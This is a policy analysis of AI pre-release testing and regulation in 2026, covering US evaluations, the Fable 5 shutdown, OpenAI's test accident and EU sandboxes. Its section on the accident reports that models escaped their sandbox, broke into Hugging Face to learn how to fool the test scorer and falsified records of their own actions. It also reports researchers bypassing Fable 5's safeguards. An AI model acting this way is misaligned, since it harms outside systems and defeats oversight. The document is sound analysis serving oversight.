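On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder. That total doesn't show how often CAISI tested a model in time to affect its release.

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few private auditors could offer.

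Reviewers often have little time, as AISI did when it reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the White House has since planned for reviews of up to 30 days.

CAISI has published detailed results on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity. The model matched American models about two months old in DeepSeek's own results, but CAISI judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier.

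The difference came largely from the choice of tests. CAISI had fixed its set of tests in advance and included two that were not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. This is good evidence that outside testers can correct a developer's flattering account of its own model. But CAISI ran these tests after DeepSeek had released the weights, so the results could only inform users.

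In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd objected that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). NIST has since listed CAISI assessments of two newer Chinese models, so the pause was either partial or temporary. CAISI probably finds it harder to publish unfavorable findings about an American developer, because it needs that developer's consent to see its next model.

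### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the institute ran on the model.

The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

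These challenges test separate skills, while a real attack requires many steps in a row. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of the ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

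The model's three successes showed that it could do this, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. However, in three of ten attempts the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system that the earlier version had failed to complete.

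Such small samples would be unreliable for deciding whether to allow a model's release. Suppose a law barred any model that took over the test network more than half the time. A model with a true success rate of 60% would still have about a 37% chance of passing a test of ten attempts. Regulators would need either more attempts, which take time and money, or a rule that bars a model after a single success.

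AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model originally failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems around the industrial equipment, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking the equipment itself. Performance was still improving when the token budget ran out, so the scores probably understate what an attacker who used more tokens could achieve.

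AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it network access. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. It did not say whether Anthropic should release the model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already decided against a public release because criminals could have used the model to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave early access to major technology, cybersecurity and financial organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also took part. Participants were to use the model to secure important software before comparable tools became widely available.

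Glasswing was partly a head start for defenders and partly a trial in real conditions. The participants were real users working on real software, and Anthropic could learn from them before giving anyone else access. But Anthropic did not need a regulator to approve a plan for the trial, and it could widen or end access at any time.

The choice of participants also limited what the trial could reveal. Professional defenders can show how well a model finds and repairs faults, but they are a poor sample for learning how the public will use it or whether its safeguards will withstand people trying to defeat them.

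Despite the restrictions, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview within about two weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) in a letter to President Trump. The group concluded that reviews before release are necessary but insufficient, and asked for a requirement to report serious incidents, even those involving unreleased models.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On that estimate, Anthropic's decision to hold the model back seems reasonable. The estimate also suggests that the model's lead could not have lasted much beyond November, when other developers would have caught up if the trend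 had continued.

### Executive Order 14409

Mythos Preview also changed American policy. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews, but on 21 May President Trump postponed signing an order, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June made reviews voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The final order set the limit at 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

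The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
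3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The third part resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government has a say in who participates. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Suppose Larkfield asks the NSA about its model eight weeks before launch and gets an answer a week later. A full 30-day review would leave 19 days for trusted partners to use the model before public release. Larkfield could skip the review, but it can't plan for one with confidence because it doesn't know the threshold.

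The review covers little of what an auditor would examine. The classified test measures cyber abilities, although Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked in May for reviews of chemical, biological and nuclear risks as well. Despite CAISI's experience, the order doesn't mention it and only requires the agencies to consult its parent department through the director of NIST.

The NSA also helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch the NSA's mistakes. It proposes bringing in research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department and do not depend on AI developers for money, and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Neither change would require officials to reveal the test.

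### The Fable 5 shutdown and the GPT-5.6 delay

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview, but with Fable 5 it mainly limited what users could do. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its announcement, describes how safeguards did this by sending some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the companion model, remained restricted.

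Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from certain foreign buyers or uses. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply and could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) describes the dispute.

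The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it do cybersecurity work it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same work and that defenders did it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

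Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. The company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. It could provide Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. Because Anthropic and the government negotiated in private, other developers still can't tell how serious a flaw must be to justify a shutdown.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a small group of partners. OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. Its executives said they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump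 administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework in early August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at a White House meeting accepted it, according to Fortune (2026), but the White House declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to see it.

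Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. A covered model must be closed (the developer keeps its weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they reportedly want models close to their final form. That should reduce the risk of testing one version and releasing another, but it leaves less time to fix problems.

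The framework's exclusion of open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Early review is most valuable for these models because an order like the one against Fable 5 could not switch off copies that people had already downloaded.

Secrecy may also discourage companies that were not at the briefing from participating, because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

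The arrangement has also affected testing by Britain's AISI. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The companies launched the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Despite its years of experience, AISI had no legal right to insist on early access, so it could lose that access at another government's request.

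### Should testing stay voluntary?

Voluntary testing can start quickly. CAISI signed its agreements without waiting for Congress, and the agencies wrote the framework in about two months. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026) argued that developers could share new models with CAISI under existing law, while another agency helped possible targets of cyberattacks prepare. Developers would have reason to cooperate because testing might protect them from a public backlash and heavier regulation.

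Keeping the testing voluntary also avoids a legal fight, at least in theory. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block a permit system that had no basis in statute. That is a good objection to creating one by executive order, but it doesn't apply if Congress passes a law. When Trump signed the order, several of its supporters, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to make the reviews mandatory.

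The best argument for voluntary testing is that developers, who now hand over models without safeguards, might share less if officials could use the results to block a launch. The Atlantic Council takes this concern seriously even though it wants clearer legal powers, and it recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. A law could require access and punish concealment, as drug law does, but inspectors would still find it harder to learn about a problem that only the developer's staff knew about.

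A weakness of a voluntary system is that the developers it most needs have the least reason to join. AISI's tests gave organisations a useful warning about Mythos Preview, and Glasswing gave some of them time to act on it. But Anthropic chose the participants and decided when to release a similar model to everyone, which it did nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. A developer in a weaker financial position might have skipped the trial.

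The American system has also lost some of the advantages of being voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the Fable 5 order implicitly threatens every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank with quite different politics, likewise describes the result as involuntary approval in practice. Both papers are largely right about the leading companies, which would take a serious risk by refusing a White House request, but a less prominent developer can still release a model that no official has tested.

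The delays were short compared with drug approval. OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. But it had no published criteria to meet and no set deadline. A less friendly administration could have made it wait much longer.

Favouritism is also a risk. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and was still in litigation with the company after the shutdown. A secret process makes it hard to dispel the suspicion that the Commerce Department acted for political reasons, though the Pentagon dispute doesn't show that it did. As a partial remedy, Americans for Responsible Innovation had suggested in May that reviewers from an agency in a legal or contract dispute with a developer should not handle that developer's models.

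The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI conduct the reviews and that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. For a model already on public sale, the finding would have to show broad, ongoing harm and reach congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. These rules would make a shutdown like Fable 5's easier to challenge, but they would not require a test before release, so Larkfield could still decline one and launch on schedule.

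## The outside review of OpenAI's July 2026 test accident

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability, the models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine how the models had behaved. The review was much like a small audit, although it had no pass mark and OpenAI set most of the terms.

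### The missed warnings

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Models in training leave messages for each other and reach the internet without permission; an internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a hacking test and decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert shows that models have taken over an internal system, and OpenAI takes it offline |
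| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Models get out again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence against its own models; it tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
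| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed report; OpenAI agrees to an outside review |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside reviewers publish separate reports |

The alarm on 27 June worked and staff traced it to the right test, so a better alarm alone would not have prevented the break-in two weeks later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself.

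By 24 July, outside experts were asking OpenAI for more information. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted the industry to learn from the case "rather than blowing past it". Fortune (2026) describes the first results, a 23-page report from Hugging Face and a seven-point update from OpenAI.

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

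The reviewers were two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They describe the terms of their review in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The original plan gave the reviewers two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded what one running copy of a model had written and done. After the reviewers raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The reviewers then traced 100 random messages between the models back to the transcripts and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is roughly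 six percentage points either way. Still, auditors should make this kind of check. Under the original plan, the reviewers would have had only the transcripts OpenAI had picked.

The reviewers had six days, which was far too little time to read everything. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million. The reviewers therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the accident, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The reviewers did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Another developer's model would have been a better choice, and one with public weights could have run on OpenAI's own computers without exposing the transcripts to a competitor.

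The two sides agreed on seven questions for the review: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The review found that about 1,200 copies of the models exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

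The reviewers also reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about why the accident happened. OpenAI's report describes an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. The reviewers found that the models already had a way to produce the answers, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored so that they could fool the scorer. If the reviewers are right, hiding the answers better would not remove the cause. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so the disagreement is good evidence that outsiders can add something even on restrictive terms.

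The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's conduct, so the reviewers could not assess its safeguards, the extent of the security failure, its investigation or its planned repairs. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and a later takeover of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The reviewers also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. An auditor would most want to know why staff let the test continue on 27 June, but OpenAI's account is the only public explanation.

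The reviewers could not query the main model, an internal research prototype. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the accident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the reviewers could study only what the model had already done, and could not rerun the test with solvable tasks or different instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. A regulator could require a developer to preserve such a model for supervised experiments in a properly isolated environment.

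OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It removed some context on how the main model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. The reviewers marked important redactions and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing, but not what it was. A law could require the same statement in every published audit with almost no added burden.

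METR took no fee, but it depends on good relations with developers. The reviewers admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the concern that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though they stand by their conclusions. An examiner with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

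OpenAI's 37-page report contains several facts that embarrass the company, including the decision on 27 June. The company also discloses that the models used an account at another, unnamed organisation and broke into an application run by a customer of the hosting company Modal.

Reporters still found gaps in what OpenAI disclosed. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the models. Its report also omitted the real messages between models that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Mission Local adds that members of Congress demanded key records with little success, and that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which its agents hijacked a German website. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account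 could help attackers, but that is a weaker reason for withholding the instructions or the existence of another incident.

After an airline accident in the United States, the airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board and preserve the wreckage and records. The board decides what to investigate and can compel evidence. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the conclusions. It aims to prevent future accidents, and American law bars the use of its final report in damages suits, which makes cooperation less risky. OpenAI, by contrast, chose whether to have a review, and its agreement determined the dates and questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. This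 would be a good start, but somebody other than the developer should decide which incidents are serious.

### Why California's law did not require a report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. The California Legislature defined this as one of four things:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
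2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt and the known damage was far from catastrophic, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the clause's conditions in July. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. They considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured.

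On 10 August an official from the emergency office told state lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Sixteen days later the outside review strengthened the case for deception. It found that the models had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The catastrophic-risk condition would still be in dispute, but this sequence of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism that a developer may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report.

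A report to the state would not have told the public much anyway, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery, until about 4 August, to send the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualified and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily announced the incident publicly on 21 July, before that deadline. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they will have the same gap when they take effect in January.

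### Risks that a market gate would miss

About 95% of the copies involved in the attack ran on the research prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release. A rule that applied only to market release would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 did go through a kind of pre-release check that summer, but the government agreed to its broad launch on 8 July, the same day that models began to get out of the test environment. Officials may have learned about the product, but their approval did not make OpenAI's tests safer.

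Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A law that required more tests before market release could increase the danger if it set no rules for running them. To find out what a model can do, testers have to switch off some of its safeguards, as OpenAI had done, so more tests would create more chances for an accident.

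If Larkfield wanted to test its model's hacking skills without safeguards, outside engineers could first try to break out of the test environment and check that alarms reach somebody with the power to stop the test. Larkfield would also write stopping rules in advance, as drug trials do. One rule might be that any attempt by the model to leave the environment stops the test, which may restart only when the outside engineers agree. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop its test on 27 June and could not have restarted it on 7 July on its own authority.

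Inspectors would not find every flaw, since the models exploited some that nobody had known about. Ajeya Cotra, one of the reviewers, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle" as models improve. She wants uniform minimum standards and models that are no longer motivated to cheat. Until someone knows how to train such models, close monitoring matters as much as isolation. After the accident, OpenAI ran the monitoring system from its commercial products on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. An inspector could have asked in June why the tests did not use that system.

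These precautions are expensive. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned in the same article that requiring such safeguards could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on those competitors by applying the rules only to dangerous tests on highly capable models. A small developer with a highly capable model would still face the full cost, unless a public institute offered a secure place to test.

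Developers should also have to notify anyone whose systems their models enter. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence, so a deadline that started at discovery would have made little difference in July. It might have helped in May, when OpenAI's models used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users in what OpenAI says was an unrelated incident. A duty to notify works only if developers also have to monitor their tests well enough to discover when a model enters someone else's systems.

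The accident also raises the question of who pays for the damage. A think-tank analyst told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. But that law mainly covers people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. A victim could sue for negligence but would have to prove carelessness, and the developer holds most of the evidence. It would be fairer to make developers pay for any damage their models do to outsiders during tests, even if the developers were not careless, because the victims neither agreed to the test nor profit from it. This rule could lead developers to test less, so it would have to come with a duty to test.

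### The response from lawmakers

California's Attorney General opened an investigation. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. It might have led OpenAI to improve its procedures, but a yearly auditor would not necessarily have been present in June.

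On 3 August the head of Hugging Face called for a law to make AI companies disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could defeat a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This might not cover models that take over only the developer's own systems, as happened in late June. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is harmed, sending a brief notice first and the details later. Their proposal would be more likely to produce a warning in time.

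In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Their statement cited the accident, but Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the bill's text was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in. According to The Next Web, the government could intervene under the bill when a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend, hides a capability from its monitors, resists shutdown, kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Defying a shutdown order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day.

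The bill exempts adversarial tests in controlled conditions, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not apply. A switch would not have helped much anyway, because OpenAI could already stop its tests at any time. It let them continue after the alert on 27 June and resumed them two days after finding the takeover on 5 July. The bill's duties to report incidents and preserve forensic records would have been more useful.

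Days after OpenAI's announcement, six House members also proposed independent security audits, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The December draft of the SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test a model before the developer's own staff used it. This testing could still come too late if the evaluators waited for a finished model, because the incidents OpenAI recorded in early May happened during training.

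## Regulatory sandboxes in the European Union, Britain and Singapore

OpenAI's accident showed that a test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. A trial with real users deliberately exposes people to possible harm, so someone must decide who may take part, how long it lasts and what would stop it. Articles 57 to 61 of the EU AI Act set detailed rules for this, but lawmakers wrote them for AI systems with a stated purpose, not for general-purpose models as such. Britain and Singapore have passed no comparable law, but companies there have tested AI applications with help from regulators and outside specialists.

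### Inside an EU sandbox

Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox, its own or shared with other countries, run by a public authority. Entry is voluntary. Once a company and the authority agree on a plan, the authority advises the company on what the AI Act requires and helps it look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company must reduce any significant risk they find. If it cannot, the authority may suspend the test or the company's participation, and must inform the AI Office. The current text is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

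At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. The company may use the report as evidence that it complies with the Act. Notified bodies and market inspectors must take the report "positively into account" to speed up their checks. This wording is odd because the report might record failures, and an assessor should take longer over a tool that misjudged a tenth of its cases. The authority can publish the report only if the company agrees, so the public might never see it.

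A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act during the test, but it remains liable for any damage to others. Suppose a start-up tests a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool turns out to mark down older people. The authority could not fine the start-up under the Act, but the rejected applicants could still sue. This seems fair, because only the state gives up a claim, and it does so to learn from the test.

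Article 58 requires the Commission to write common rules on who may enter a sandbox, how companies apply and leave, and on what terms (the European Commission's *Article 58* reproduces the version before the 2026 amendments). Small companies can normally enter for free, and applicants should get an answer within three months. Larkfield wants to launch in eight weeks, so it might not have an answer by then. The Commission published a draft of the common rules in December 2025.

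Article 59 lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are developing a system in the public interest, for example in health care. The data must be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or synthetic data must not be enough to meet them. The processing also may not lead to decisions affecting the people in the data, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) singles out as particularly challenging. A hospital could therefore use old scans to develop software that detects tumours, but could not change a patient's treatment because of what the software found in that patient's old scan. Article 59 does not authorise live trials, though it helps companies prepare for them.

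### Trials outside a sandbox

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets a company test a high-risk system on real people without entering a sandbox. The company must meet the article's conditions even if it describes the trial as research, because the Act's research exemption excludes real-world testing.

Suppose the bank among Larkfield's customers also builds a tool on the model to score loan applicants. The Act treats such a tool as high-risk. The table shows the main conditions for a trial, taken from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*.

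| Subject | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| Approval | Submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and wait for approval; 30 days without an answer counts as approval, unless national law rules this out |
| Registration | Enter the trial in an EU database under its own number |
| Length | Finish within six months, or within twelve if it notifies the authority of an extension and explains it |
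| Consent | Get informed consent from each applicant, and let anyone leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted |
| Vulnerable people | Protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability |
| Supervision | Appoint qualified staff with the authority to oversee the trial |
| Reversal | Make sure that it can reverse and disregard every score |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents, and fix the cause at once or suspend the trial |
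| Damage | Pay for harm under ordinary liability law |

A bank testing a scoring system must tell applicants, before they consent, the trial's purpose and length, any inconvenience it may cause, their right to refuse, and how to ask the bank to disregard a score. The bank must also date the consent and give each applicant a copy, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then not negatively affect the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.

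The authority can demand information and inspect the trial without warning. Under Article 76 it can also suspend the trial, end it or order changes after a serious incident, or if it has other grounds to think the bank is breaking the conditions. The bank must tell the authority how the trial turned out, but Article 60 does not prevent it from using the tool after a bad result. The bank would still have to meet the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems once those apply. For a loan-scoring tool, it would check its own compliance.

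Approval by silence, a weakness of the American drug law of 1938, is less risky here because the authority can stop a trial later and a trial involves far fewer people than a market release. The rule on extensions is harder to defend. A company can extend a trial from six months to twelve by sending a notice, even if the first six went badly, unless the authority steps in.

The condition on reversal suits a loan score much better than a general-purpose assistant. A bank employee can ignore the score and decide the case afresh, but nobody can reverse medical advice that a user has already followed, or recall an email that an AI agent has sent to a stranger. A trial of such an assistant would need other protections, such as a person who approves each action before the agent takes it or a limit on the subjects it may discuss, though both would make the trial less like ordinary use.

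### How a general-purpose model fits in

Larkfield's own chat app would not normally be high-risk, so Article 60 does not cover it. According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a real-world test does not count as a market release if it meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. A public trial outside both articles would therefore probably be an ordinary release, however few people took part. If Larkfield wants a trial that legally comes before release, it has to enter a sandbox under Article 57, which refers to innovative AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones.

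Even in a sandbox, the model's legal status is unclear, though lawmakers could settle it with one sentence. The definition protects the AI system on trial but does not mention the model inside it. If Larkfield supplied its model to the hospital group for a sandbox trial of the note-summarising tool, a court might conclude that Larkfield had placed the model on the market, which would trigger the duties on general-purpose models.

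The evidence would also be scattered. The hospital group, the bank and any of the two thousand software firms could each run a trial in a different country, under a different authority. The same fault in the model might cause a wrong dose in one trial and an invented account balance in another. The Commission, which supervises the model, can read the exit reports only if the companies agree. National authorities must publish annual reports on incidents and lessons, but those may arrive a year after the trials. Nobody is responsible for noticing when errors in different trials have the same cause.

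### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gave member states another year to open their sandboxes, until 2 August 2027. It also allows the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox. This would be open to systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that developed it, and to AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for most regulated products, critical infrastructure, and systems supplied by the police or by banks.

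Larkfield's chat app would qualify for the sandbox, and the AI Office, which enforces the duties on Larkfield's model, would supervise the trial. This is the closest EU law comes to a supervised trial of general-purpose AI before release. But the European Parliament and Council wrote that the AI Office "may" establish the sandbox, and set no date. The law firm CMS expected it to open in 2028, based on the Commission's original proposal. Small and medium-sized companies would have priority, so a developer as large as Larkfield might have to wait behind firms whose systems reach far fewer people.

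The Omnibus also allows more testing outside sandboxes. Article 60 originally covered only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets each country allow trials of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery. The country must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the company and the authority must agree on a plan.

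The Commission now also chooses the assessor for some high-risk systems. If a system needs an outside conformity assessment before sale and falls under the AI Office, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. Among the uses the Act lists, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently need an outside assessment. The company still pays the notified body directly. This arrangement is better than having the company choose its own assessor, as PIP did, but it lacks the random assignment and repeat checks of the Gujarat reform, and very few systems will go through the procedure.

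The same law weakened the reason to run a trial by postponing the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the requirements apply, the bank may put its loan tool into service without meeting them, and the tool stays exempt afterwards unless the bank significantly changes its design. The bank might still want a trial out of caution, but it has little reason to ask for consent and file a plan if it is in a hurry.

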